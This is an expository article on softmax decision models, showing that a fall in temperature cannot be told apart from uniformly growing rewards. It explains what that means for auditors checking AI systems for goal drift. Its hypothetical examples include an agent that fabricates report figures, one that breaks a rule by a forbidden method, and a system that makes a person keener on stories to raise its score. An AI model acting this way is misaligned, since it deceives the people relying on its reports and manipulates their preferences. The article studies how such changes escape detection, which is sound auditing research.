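# Telling a change of temperature from a change of reward in softmax models of agents

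## Softmax agents, temperature and reward

A softmax agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that picks better options more often than worse ones but doesn't always pick the best. One number, the temperature, sets how random its choices are. The model is widely used in psychology, economics and artificial intelligence (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*).

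Suppose such an agent chooses among the same three options, A, B and C, every day. It picks A 51% of the time in January, 67% in February and 87% in March. Its temperature may have fallen, so that it still prefers A by the same margin but acts on that preference more consistently. Or its reward may have changed, so that it prefers A by a larger margin. An auditor checking an AI system for goal drift, a departure over time from the objective it started with, would worry about a change of reward but not a change of temperature.

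### The parts of the model

At each step the agent is in a *state* s, which includes everything about its situation that affects what happens next. It takes an *action* a and receives a *reward* r(s, a), a number that scores the action. It then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on s and a. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies them by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now.

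The *action value* Q(s, a) combines the immediate reward with the discounted worth of what follows. For an agent that acts as well as possible from the next step on, it is

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state and E averages over the states that might come next. A perfect maximiser would take the action with the highest value every time. A softmax agent spreads its choices:

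π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ)

The sum runs over all available actions a′, and the positive number λ is the *temperature*. When λ is very high, the agent picks each action with nearly equal probability. As λ approaches zero, the agent almost always picks the best action.

The *log-odds* of two actions are the (natural) logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For a softmax agent the sum in the denominator cancels and leaves something very simple:

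log [ π(a|s) / π(b|s) ] = ( Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) ) / λ

Only the difference between the two values matters, and a third option has no effect on the ratio.

If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the choice has no later consequences, each option's value is just its reward. At λ = 1 the three weights are exp(2) = 7.39, exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(0) = 1. They add up to 11.11, so A's share is 7.39/11.11, or 67%.

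| λ | A (reward 2) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 0) | Log-odds, A over B | Log-odds, A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 2 | 4 |

(Two of the rows add up to 101 because of rounding.) The column for A matches January, February and March with no change in reward. This does not establish that the temperature changed rather than the rewards, because a softmax agent's choices reveal only reward divided by λ.

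### Two agents that share the formula

The softmax formula leaves open which action values go into it, and researchers use two answers.

A *Boltzmann-rational* agent applies softmax to the ordinary optimal values Q\*. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes it as a form of noisy optimality. Oddly, the agent values the future as though it will choose optimally from the next step on, even though it will choose at random again.

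An *entropy-regularised* agent has no such mismatch, because randomness is part of its objective. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

It is zero when one action has all the probability and log 3, about 1.10, when three actions are equally likely. Down the rows of the table it falls from 1.02 to 0.83 to 0.44. The agent maximises the expected discounted sum of r + λH over the whole future. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the solution, which is again a softmax policy, but over *soft* action values:

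Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ V_soft(s′) ]

V_soft(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q_soft(s, a)/λ)

V_soft is the *soft value* of a state, and the two lines together form the *soft Bellman equation*. The logarithm of the sum replaces the maximum in the ordinary recursion. The soft value is at least as large as the maximum and, with n actions, exceeds it by at most λ log n. For A, B and C, the soft value is 3.36 at λ = 2 and falls to 2.41 and then 2.07 as λ decreases, approaching 2, the highest available reward. Each of these values equals the agent's average reward plus λ times its entropy.

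In a one-off choice like the one in the table, the two agents behave identically. They behave differently when actions lead to futures with different amounts of choice. For example, an agent might choose between two doors, where the left door leads to a room with one button and the right door to a room with two. Each button gives a reward of 1, and the episode ends after one press. The doors have equal ordinary values, so a Boltzmann-rational agent goes through each half the time. An entropy-regularised agent also values having two buttons to choose from, even though it prefers neither of them, so it values the right-hand room at 1 + λ log 2 and the left-hand room at only 1. With γ = 0.9, the log-odds of going right are 0.9 log 2, about 0.62, and the agent goes right 65% of the time.

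Skalse and Abate give an example of how an entropy bonus could model a person's choices. A traveller must choose between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several connections. If the traveller expects to make occasional mistakes, they may take the direct train, and the entropy bonus roughly captures this preference for plans that still work after a mistake.

Symbols vary between authors. Jeon and colleagues write β for 1/λ, as do Skalse and Abate for the Boltzmann-rational agent. Skalse and Abate call β the temperature, although a higher β means less randomness.

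### Why model choice this way

A perfect maximiser almost always has a single best action in each state, so a model of perfect maximisation predicts that everybody in the same situation will do the same thing, which people don't. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists account for this by assuming that each option's appeal includes a momentary shock that the person sees and the observer does not. The person takes the option with the highest total appeal, so they are neither exploring nor making mistakes. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the observer sees exactly softmax choices, and λ is the scale of the shocks. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that this agent and the entropy-regularised one, with the same reward and matching scales, produce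 the same distribution of observed behaviour.

Other derivations give the same formula. Jeon and colleagues start from a person who settles for "good enough" and on average falls short of the best reward by some fixed amount. Of all the choice patterns with that shortfall, softmax has the highest entropy, so it builds in no further assumptions. A larger shortfall goes with a higher λ; in the table, the shortfall is 0.68 at λ = 2, 0.42 at λ = 1 and 0.15 at λ = 0.5. Rawat and Rust also cite a derivation by Matějka and McKay in which learning about the options takes effort, measured using entropy, though it covers only one-off choices. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a similar idea from Ortega and Braun, whose agent starts out indifferent and can put only limited effort into finding out which actions are good.

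These derivations give the same formula but interpret λ differently. A fall in λ could mean that the agent explores less, that its hidden tastes fluctuate less, that it has raised its standards, or that information has become easier to acquire. Saying that the agent has stopped exploring is therefore an interpretation, even for an observer who knows that only λ has changed.

The softmax model also has trouble with systematic mistakes, which people do make, because it treats mistakes as random noise that is less likely the more reward it loses. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) gives the example of a maze-walker who can look only a few steps ahead and so takes paths that no reward function would make optimal. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) reports experiments in which a model that allows for systematic error predicted people better than Boltzmann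 rationality did. It concludes that if a model cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the correct reward from behaviour.

### Why the temperature usually falls

Many agents must learn the rewards as they act, and randomness helps them do so. Artint.info's *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* explains that an agent that always exploits its current best guess never explores enough to find out that an action with a low estimate is in fact better. But exploration reduces reward, and an agent that stays at λ = 1 in the table keeps giving up 0.42 per choice even after it has nothing left to learn. *Annealing* therefore starts at a high temperature and lowers it over time.

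The right speed for lowering the temperature λ is hard to find. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) studies bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards. It shows that when there are two options whose averages differ by Δ, λ has to fall about as fast as Δ/log t, where t is the number of choices so far. Otherwise the agent chooses the worse option too often, even if it knows both averages exactly.

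Cooling too fast is worse. In their example, one option always pays ½, while the other is a gamble that pays 1 slightly more than half the time and otherwise nothing. Suppose the agent's first try at the gamble pays nothing, so that it estimates the gamble's value as zero. If the temperature λ stays below 1/(2 log t) from the start, there is a real chance that the agent soon stops choosing the gamble for good. The total loss then grows in proportion to the number of choices. To an observer, this agent would seem to strongly prefer the safe option, even though its reward favours the gamble.

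*Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) kept λ fixed in its experiments instead of annealing it, citing earlier evidence that lowering λ over time brought no practical advantage. The risk of lowering λ also depends on the available options. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proved that annealed softmax comes close to the best achievable performance when there are a great many options and many are nearly as good as the best, because a random error then usually leads to another good option. Still, annealing is common enough that an observer who sees a learning agent's choices grow more concentrated should expect a falling λ to be part of the reason.

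### From behaviour back to reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. It requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the agent chooses actions given its reward function. The usual models are the perfect maximiser, the Boltzmann-rational agent and the entropy-regularised agent.

How accurate the inferred reward must be depends on its use. Rawat and Rust describe a system that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to recommend better routes. Skalse and Abate observe that for imitation of this kind, it does not fundamentally matter whether the inferred reward is what the travellers really care about. It matters a great deal when the question is whether an agent has come to want A more.

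In econometrics, a quantity is *identifiable* if the full distribution of observations determines it, perhaps up to some stated ambiguity. Two models are *observationally equivalent* if they give every possible observation the same probability, so no amount of data can tell them apart. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, traces the textbook example to the economist Philip Wright. In 1915 Wright pointed out that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which oddly sloped upwards, was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. More prices and quantities of the same kind would have made the estimate of the supply curve more precise without revealing the demand curve.

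In the table, rewards of 12, 11 and 10 give the same shares as 2, 1 and 0 at every temperature, because softmax depends only on the differences between rewards. The level of reward therefore can't be identified from these choices and can be stated only up to an additive constant. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) show more generally, in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, that an entropy-regularised agent's reward determines its policy but can't be uniquely recovered from it. The coefficient 1/λ, which sets the temperature, is also not identifiable without a calibration reward, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

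Identification assumes unlimited data. *Estimation* is the separate problem of getting close to the answer with the data available, where more data does help. From 100 choices at λ = 1, an observer can estimate A's share of 67% to within about ten percentage points. At λ = 0.5, there is a one-in-five chance that C never appears in 100 choices, in which case the raw estimate of A's log-odds over C is infinite.

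Cao and colleagues separate estimating an agent's policy from inferring its reward. An observer first counts how often the agent takes each action in each state, which reveals the policy in the long run, and then works out which rewards could have produced it. The counting step assumes that the policy stays fixed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) notes that an observer cannot always easily tell whether this is true, and *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) found evidence that assuming a fixed policy harms inference when the person is still learning.

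An observer who pooled equal numbers of the opening agent's choices from January, February and March would find shares of 68%, 22% and 10%. These shares almost exactly match the λ = 1 row of the table, so the agent would look as if it had never changed.

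## Why a falling temperature and a growing reward look the same

If every reward and the temperature grow by the same factor, a softmax agent's choices stay exactly as they were. For a one-off choice the proof takes one line. Multiply the rewards and λ by any positive number c, and c cancels inside each exponential:

exp( c·r(a) / (c·λ) ) = exp( r(a)/λ )

Multiplying the reward r and the temperature λ by the same positive factor c leaves each option's weight, and therefore its share, unchanged, so an observer can't tell (r, λ) from (cr, cλ) by watching choices. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) explain in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* that an observer can't distinguish a highly rational player with little at stake from a highly irrational player with a lot at stake. The factor c also cancels in the two-player games they study, where each player's best choice depends on what the other tends to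 do.

For one-off choices, the only other ambiguity is an additive constant in the reward. If two softmax agents choose each option with the same probability, their log-odds are equal, and so are their reward differences divided by their temperatures. One agent's reward must then be a positive multiple of the other's, plus a constant.

### Rewriting a cooling schedule as a growing reward

Suppose the reward r stays fixed while the temperature follows some schedule, with value λ_t at time t. Choose any constant temperature λ_0 and set c = λ_0/λ_t at each moment. The cooling agent then makes the same choices as an agent that stays at λ_0 and has the reward (λ_0/λ_t)·r. For the agent that chose among A, B and C in January, February and March, with λ_0 = 2, the two accounts are:

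| Month | Cooling agent: λ | Cooling agent: rewards of A, B, C | Other agent: λ | Other agent: rewards of A, B, C | Shares of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 51%, 31%, 19% |
| February | 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% |
| March | 0.5 | 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 8, 4, 0 | 87%, 12%, 2% |

We can infer from the choices that r/λ quadrupled between January and March, but not how much of the change came from the temperature and how much from the rewards. The temperature may have halved while the rewards doubled. It may also have risen to 4 while the rewards grew eightfold, or fallen to an eighth of its old value while the rewards halved.

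Reverdy and Leonard (2015), in *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions*, use this rewriting for convenience. They consider the schedule λ_t = ν/log t, where t counts decisions and ν is an unknown constant. They then treat the agent as having a constant temperature ν and option values that grow in proportion to log t, so that every value doubles between the tenth decision and the hundredth. They can estimate ν because they assume that the true values are known and constant and that the schedule has this form. Without those assumptions, the same choices would also fit an agent that came to care twice as much about everything over that interval. The bandit learners that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues studied need a schedule of the same logarithmic form, so the choices of an agent that explores at a sensible rate could also be explained by rewards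 that grow with experience.

Researchers often remove the ambiguity by fixing the scale of the reward. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which infers reward weights from choices between pairs, requires the weights to add up to 1 and can then solve for a single temperature. This works for describing one agent at one time. But an analyst who applied the rule separately to each month's data would report any uniform growth in the weights as a fall in temperature, because the rule keeps their sum fixed. Virk and colleagues instead fix the overall size of the reward, and show that if the assumed size is wrong by some factor, the estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor. The error doesn't change the estimate of which features matter more than others.

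### Choices with later consequences

A sequential agent's action values include future rewards, but c still cancels if the agent is Boltzmann-rational. Multiplying every reward by c multiplies both sides of the recursion for Q\* by c, because the largest of several numbers is still the largest after all of them are multiplied by the same positive factor. Dividing cQ\* by cλ then gives the same log-odds as before.

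For an entropy-regularised agent, multiplying the rewards and the temperature by c turns the objective, the discounted sum of r + λH, into c times itself, so the same policy comes out best. The soft value also scales as it should:

cλ log Σ exp( cQ_soft(s, a)/(cλ) ) = c · V_soft(s)

*Latent Space Policies for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses this fact to omit the temperature from its equations, since the temperature "can always be subsumed into the reward". Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who assumes the wrong constant temperature, for either kind of agent, still infers the right reward, except for its scale and the ambiguities that would exist even with the right temperature.

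Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, point out that the scale of the rewards affects how an entropy-regularised agent behaves, unlike a perfect maximiser, and that a poorly chosen temperature can badly damage its performance. To address this, their algorithm adjusts the temperature λ during training to hold the policy's average entropy at a target. If all the rewards doubled, the algorithm would eventually double the temperature too, and the agent would choose as it did before. Uniform growth in the rewards therefore couldn't be detected from the agent's behaviour once the temperature had adjusted.

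### Annealing that the agent doesn't expect

These proofs assume that the temperature stays constant over the agent's planning horizon. Under annealing it changes, and the effect depends on whether the agent plans for those changes.

Suppose the agent doesn't anticipate changes in temperature. In each phase it solves its problem as though the current temperature λ_t were permanent, acts on the solution, and solves the problem again when the temperature changes. Each phase is then a constant-temperature problem, so the agent behaves exactly like one with temperature λ_0 and reward (λ_0/λ_t)·r. For this equivalence to hold, the comparison agent must also treat its current reward as permanent, even though the reward keeps growing.

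The algorithm of Haarnoja and colleagues is close to this case. Their derivation gives each time step its own temperature and works backwards, so an action's value depends on later temperatures. The practical version instead calculates values with a single current temperature.

The distinction hardly matters for a Boltzmann-rational agent, because its values Q\* don't depend on λ. Knowing that its temperature will soon fall therefore gives it no reason to act differently today.

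### Annealing that the agent expects

An entropy-regularised agent that knows its schedule behaves differently, because the entropy it expects to enjoy later is worth less at a lower temperature. Let there be a final step, after which nothing has any value. The soft Bellman equation, with a temperature for each step, becomes

Q_t(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ V_{t+1}(s′) ]

V_t(s) = λ_t log Σ exp( Q_t(s, a)/λ_t )

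and the agent chooses action a with probability exp( (Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s))/λ_t ).

The aim is to find a reward g_t that would make an agent at the fixed temperature λ_0, which also looks ahead, behave in the same way. Multiply all the values at step t by λ_0/λ_t. Dividing the new values by λ_0 gives the same result as dividing the old ones by λ_t, so the policy is unchanged. For the new values to belong to a fixed-temperature agent, they must satisfy that agent's own Bellman equation:

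(λ_0/λ_t) · Q_t(s, a) = g_t(s, a) + γ · (λ_0/λ_{t+1}) · E[ V_{t+1}(s′) ]

Substituting for Q_t and solving for g_t gives

g_t(s, a) = (λ_0/λ_t) · r(s, a) + γλ_0 · (1/λ_t − 1/λ_{t+1}) · E[ V_{t+1}(s′) ]

The first term is the pure rescaling from the one-off case. The second is a correction, which disappears if the temperature stays the same from one step to the next or if the agent ignores the future. When the agent is cooling, the bracket is negative, so the correction lowers the reward of actions that lead to valuable states. It is needed because an agent that sees its rewards growing has a reason to wait for the larger ones, whereas the cooling agent has no such reason. (Other rewards would fit the same behaviour, since inverse reinforcement learning never singles out one.)

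Dividing the values at step t by λ_t alone gives a simpler description. The agent behaves as though it had a temperature of 1, a reward of r/λ_t, and a discount factor of γλ_{t+1}/λ_t in place of γ. Under geometric cooling, where the temperature falls by the same proportion at every step, this discount factor is constant. An agent with γ = 0.9 that cools by 10% per step is indistinguishable from one at a constant temperature whose rewards grow by 11% per step and whose discount factor is 0.81. The drop in the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.81 exactly offsets the growth in rewards.

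We can check the formula by hand on a two-step problem. At the first step, an agent can either take a reward of 1 and stop, or get nothing and choose between rewards of 1 and 0 at the second step. Its discount factor is 0.9. The agent knows that its temperature is 1 at the first step and 0.5 at the second.

For the cooling agent, the second choice has a soft value of 0.5 · log(exp(2) + 1), or 1.063. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 1.063 = 0.957, slightly less than the reward on offer, so the agent takes the reward 51% of the time.

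Rescaling the rewards alone does not reproduce this behavior. At a fixed temperature of 1, it changes the second-step rewards to 2 and 0, which raises the soft value of the second-step choice to 2.127 and the value of waiting to 1.914. An agent that foresaw this would take the immediate reward only 29% of the time. The correction gives waiting a reward of 0.9 × (1 − 2) × 1.063 = −0.957, which brings the value of waiting back to 0.957 and the probability of taking the immediate reward back to 51%. At the second step, the cooling agent and the corrected fixed-temperature agent both choose the better option 88% of the time.

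An agent that didn't expect its temperature to fall would value the second choice at log(exp(1) + 1), or 1.313, and would take the immediate reward 45% of the time. So expecting a lower temperature later can change how an agent behaves now, before its temperature has fallen.

The corrected reward differs from the original in more than scale, because it penalizes waiting by 0.957 and the real reward doesn't penalize waiting at all. An observer who assumed a constant temperature and a discount factor of 0.9 could fit this agent's behavior perfectly and wrongly conclude that it dislikes waiting. Skalse and Abate show that a similar mistake, assuming a slightly wrong discount factor, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Cooling misleads the observer only about scale if the agent doesn't expect it, but when the agent does expect it, a fixed reward can look as though its trade-offs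 have changed.

### Temperature can imitate few changes of reward

Some path of rewards reproduces every path of temperatures. In fact, a reward that may change at each step can reproduce any behaviour at all, as long as every action keeps some chance of being chosen. This follows from a finite-horizon result of Cao and colleagues, and its simplest case has a short proof. Take any sequence of policies π_t and define the reward

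r_t(s, a) = λ_0 log π_t(a|s)

At the last step, the soft value of each state is λ_0 times the log of the sum of the probabilities, which is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. There is then no future value to add at the step before, so its soft values are also zero, and so on back to the first step. The softmax formula therefore returns π_t at every step.

This makes a changing reward a very weak hypothesis. It would fit equally well an agent whose temperature fell, one whose preferences changed, and one whose behavior drifted at random, so a good fit is not evidence that the reward changed.

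A temperature path is much more restricted, because it supplies only one number at each moment. In a one-off choice among n options, a change of temperature multiplies all n − 1 independent log-odds by the same factor, so a pure temperature change is testable. Suppose that C's reward rises from 0 to 1 while A and B stay at 2 and 1. At λ = 1 the shares become 58%, 21% and 21%. No temperature could produce these shares from the original rewards, because B would stay ahead of C at any finite temperature, and a temperature high enough to nearly close that gap would also nearly eliminate A's lead.

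With only two options, there is only one log-odds, so the restriction nearly disappears. Cutting the temperature to a third has the same effect as increasing the reward gap between A and B from 1 to 3. A change of temperature can't create or reverse a preference, but it can imitate any other change in a one-off choice between two options. This matters in practice because much preference data consists of pairwise choices. An observer who sees repeated choices between the same two options might reasonably suspect a change of reward only when the preferred option changes, but even that rule can fail for an entropy-regularised agent.

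### A preference that reverses as the agent cools

Suppose an agent has two actions. The first earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The second earns nothing and leads to a room with eight buttons, each of which also earns nothing and ends the episode. There is no discounting, and the temperature stays constant within each episode.

An entropy-regularised agent values the room at λ log 8, or 2.08λ, for its entropy alone. The log-odds of going to the room are

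( λ log 8 − 1 ) / λ = 2.08 − 1/λ

At λ = 1 they are positive, and at λ = 0.25 they are negative. The agent therefore changes from preferring the room to preferring the reward:

| λ | Log-odds of the room, entropy-regularised | Goes to the room, entropy-regularised | Goes to the room, Boltzmann-rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 75% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 52% | 12% |
| 0.25 | −1.92 | 13% | 2% |

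Every row uses the same reward function. The preference reverses at λ = 1/log 8, about 0.48, where λ times the entropy available in the room equals 1.

Temperature affects this agent's decision in two ways. As in any softmax agent, it divides the difference between the action values, which only changes how consistently the agent chooses. It also sets how much weight entropy gets within those values, so a change in temperature changes the values themselves.

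The equivalence between temperature and reward still holds here. An agent that stays at λ = 1 while the first action's reward grows from 1 to 4 goes through the same reversal, since log 8 − 4 is also −1.92. Because the buttons earn zero, this change multiplies every reward by four. It would be a mistake to conclude from the reversal that the agent's reward now ranks outcomes differently.

A Boltzmann-rational agent can't do this. It values the room at zero at every temperature, and its log-odds of going there are −1/λ. In general, its log-odds are a difference in value that doesn't depend on λ, divided by λ. Since λ is positive, cooling makes the log-odds larger in size but never changes their sign. The same is true of an entropy-regularised agent making a one-off choice, because there is no later entropy to count. Skalse and Abate note that a Boltzmann-rational agent always gives the optimal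 action the highest probability, whereas an entropy-regularised agent may give a suboptimal action a higher probability.

The attraction of useless buttons comes from a known feature of entropy regularisation. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) gives a similar example, with n zero-reward actions in the later state, except that both of the first actions earn the same reward. The temperature then cancels out, so the agent takes the direct route with probability 1/(n + 1) at any temperature. In the button example, the temperature can change which route the agent favours because the two routes earn different rewards.

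Researchers disagree about whether an agent ought to behave this way. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, defends the entropy bonus as an option premium, meaning the value of being able to choose an action rather than having the outcome imposed. On this view, the ordinary and soft Bellman equations differ only in whether the agent values its own ability to choose. Removing an action that the agent takes with probability p lowers the soft value by −λ log(1 − p). Removing one of the eight buttons would therefore lower it by 0.13λ, even though that button gives no reward and seven identical ones remain. Pitis accepts that the assumptions behind this formula fail when actions are similar or redundant, as the eight buttons are.

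Mohammadpour and colleagues treat the effect as a flaw. They argue that the amount of regularisation in a state shouldn't depend on how many actions it has, and they propose dividing the temperature in each state by the logarithm of that number. The room is then worth λ however many buttons it contains. This makes the buttons less attractive, but the agent's preference still reverses, since it prefers the room when λ is above 1 and the reward when λ is below 1.

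Another variant removes the pull. It replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty, also weighted by λ, for how far the agent's action probabilities are from equal, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Pressing the eight buttons at random incurs no penalty and earns no bonus, so the room is worth zero. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) compared such an agent with one motivated purely by the entropy of its future paths. The entropy agent sought out states with many actions. The KL agent was drawn equally to states with many actions and states with only one, including those that amounted to death in the simulation, and it died quickly.

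The KL agent can also reverse a preference as it cools, but for a different reason. Its value for a state lies between the average and the maximum of the values of the actions there, and moves from near the average toward the maximum as the temperature falls. Suppose that one of the eight buttons earns 2 and the others still earn nothing. The room is worth 0.59 to this agent at λ = 1 and 1.48 at λ = 0.25, while the direct reward stays at 1. The agent therefore goes to the room 40% of the time at the higher temperature and 87% at the lower one. It prefers the certain reward when hot because it would often press a wrong button in the room, and it prefers the room when cooler because it would almost always press the right one.

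Both kinds of reversal require the two actions to have different next-state probabilities. If the probabilities are the same, the future values cancel from the actions' log-odds, leaving only (r(s, a) − r(s, b))/λ. Lowering the temperature can therefore strengthen a preference between the two actions but cannot reverse it.

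## When a rescaled reward counts as a change of objective

An auditor who can't tell cooling from uniform growth in reward might decide that the difference doesn't matter. An agent whose rewards all double still ranks every outcome as it did before, so arguably it still has the same objective. The argument runs as follows:

1. Utility, in the sense that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the word in 1944, is unique only up to a positive multiple and an added constant.
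2. Uniform rescaling therefore changes no preference, even over gambles.
3. So if an agent's behaviour fits pure annealing, the auditor has missed no change of objective.

The first step is a theorem. The second holds only if the rescaling covers everything the agent cares about, and the third doesn't follow from the other two.

### Why the scale of utility is arbitrary

Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured how much an agent values an option by offering the agent gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The traveller is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok must then have a utility of 0.75 if Amsterdam has 0 and Cardiff 1, or a utility of 4 if Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5. Both sets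 of utilities describe the traveller's preferences equally well.

The same reasoning covers any number of options. For each option x, find the chance p at which the agent is indifferent between x and a gamble that gives the best option with probability p and the worst otherwise. Every utility function that fits the agent must then satisfy

u(x) = p · u(best) + (1 − p) · u(worst)

The agent's preferences fix p, so only u(best) and u(worst) are free. Choosing them amounts to choosing a scale and a constant. Denti (2015) gives a short general proof in *Expected Utility*.

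For the agent that chooses among A, B and C with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, B is worth as much as an even chance of A or C. That is still true when the rewards are 8, 4 and 0. In a one-off choice between B and the gamble, a softmax agent would pick each half the time with either set of rewards, at any temperature.

Skalse and Abate prove a counterpart for sequential choices. Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other, apart from two kinds of adjustment. The first moves reward between earlier and later steps and adds the same amount to every policy's total. The second moves reward between an action's possible results without changing the action's expected reward.

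These theorems concern rankings, but a softmax agent doesn't always choose the option it ranks highest. Doubling every reward at a fixed temperature makes it choose its best option more often, although its preferences haven't changed. Skalse and Abate show that some effect of this kind is unavoidable if behaviour varies continuously with reward. If behaviour never depended on the scale of the reward, shrinking any reward towards zero would leave behaviour unchanged, so by continuity every agent would behave like one with no reward at all. Scale therefore affects how often an agent errs, but an auditor looking only for a change of objective can reasonably ignore this.

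### Quantities that keep their size

Suppose an agent can either do a task or rest. The task is worth 2 and the effort costs 1.5, so doing it beats resting by 0.5. If the task's worth halves and the effort still costs 1.5, resting wins by 0.5. At a starting temperature of 1, the possibilities compare as follows:

| What happens | Task's worth | Effort cost | Advantage over rest | λ | Does the task |
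|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 62% |
| Worth and cost both halve | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 56% |
| Temperature doubles | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 56% |
| Only the task's worth halves | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 38% |

The last row halves what every task is worth but leaves the effort unchanged. The agent's choices depend on worth minus effort, so this changes the trade-off between the two. A uniform rescaling would have to halve the effort as well, which is easy to miss if you think of the reward as only what the agent gets for tasks.

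When a penalty stays fixed, growth in the other rewards can be more worrying than shrinkage. Suppose an agent can attempt a task by a permitted method that works 60% of the time, or by a forbidden method that always works but incurs a penalty of 1.5. When success is worth 2, the permitted method is worth 1.2 and the forbidden one 0.5, so at λ = 1 the agent breaks the rule 33% of the time. Cooling to λ = 0.25 cuts this to 6%. If λ instead stays at 1 and the value of success rises to 8, with the penalty still 1.5, the methods are worth 4.8 and 6.5, and the agent breaks the rule 85% of the time. On tasks without a penalty, the cooled agent and the agent with the larger reward would behave identically.

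An outside option can have the same effect as the penalty. A worker whose job becomes half as rewarding may leave for another job whose appeal hasn't changed. When developers train language models by reinforcement learning, the fixed quantity can be a penalty for departing from a reference policy. If an observer has good reason to think that some reward difference has kept its size, they can measure the other differences against it.

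An entropy-regularised agent has a built-in quantity of this kind, λ times its entropy. In the example with eight useless buttons, the agent gave up the room both when the temperature fell and when the reward grew instead. If Pitis is right that the entropy bonus is a real premium on having options, then the agent's trade-off between reward and freedom of choice changed in both cases, and even annealing alone can change the agent's objective.

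Scale also matters when we add different agents' utilities. Suppose two travellers both assign 0 to Amsterdam, 0.75 to Bangkok and 1 to Cardiff, and one will get a trip to Cardiff and the other a trip to Bangkok. The total is 1.75 whoever gets Cardiff. If the first traveller's utilities double, the total is 2.75 when that traveller gets Cardiff and 2.5 otherwise. We could not tell from either traveller's own choices that the better allocation had changed.

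The same problem arises when we add up one person's rewards from different times. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems that serve people whose reward functions change, partly because of what the systems do. One objective it examines scores each moment by the person's reward function at that moment. Suppose a system can either tell a person one story a day, worth 1 each, or spend a day making the person twice as keen on stories, which is worth nothing in itself. Over three days, telling stories throughout scores 3, while spending the first day making the person keener scores 0 + 2 + 2 = 4, so the system would do the latter. Yet three days of stories scores higher under both the original reward function (3 to 2) and the doubled one (6 to 4). The uniform rescaling has changed what the system does, even though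 it gives the person no reason to want anything different.

### Outcomes that the test never offers

Even if every cost and penalty did scale with the rewards, the third step would work only if the auditor had seen enough of the agent's choices. Suppose the agent can finish a report (A), leave it half done (B) or make up the figures (C). The rewards for A, B and C change from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 3, with λ fixed at 1. If the auditor only ever offers A and B, the agent goes from choosing A 73% of the time to 88%, exactly as it would if the temperature had halved.

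Offering all three options would have distinguished the two explanations. A cooled agent with the original rewards would make up the figures 2% of the time, and the agent whose rewards changed would do so 24% of the time. The second agent now prefers making up the figures to leaving the report unfinished, which the auditor could never learn by repeating the choice between A and B.

A larger test helps only with the outcomes it includes. Skalse and Abate point out that the reward for a transition that never occurs can change arbitrarily without affecting behaviour. Rewards for transitions that do occur can also change unnoticed if the changes cancel out. Suppose an action has two equally likely results, each worth 1. If their rewards change to 11 and −9, the action's expected reward is still 1, and the agent behaves as before. In a new environment where the first result has a 40% chance, the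 action is worth 1 under the old rewards and −1 under the new ones.

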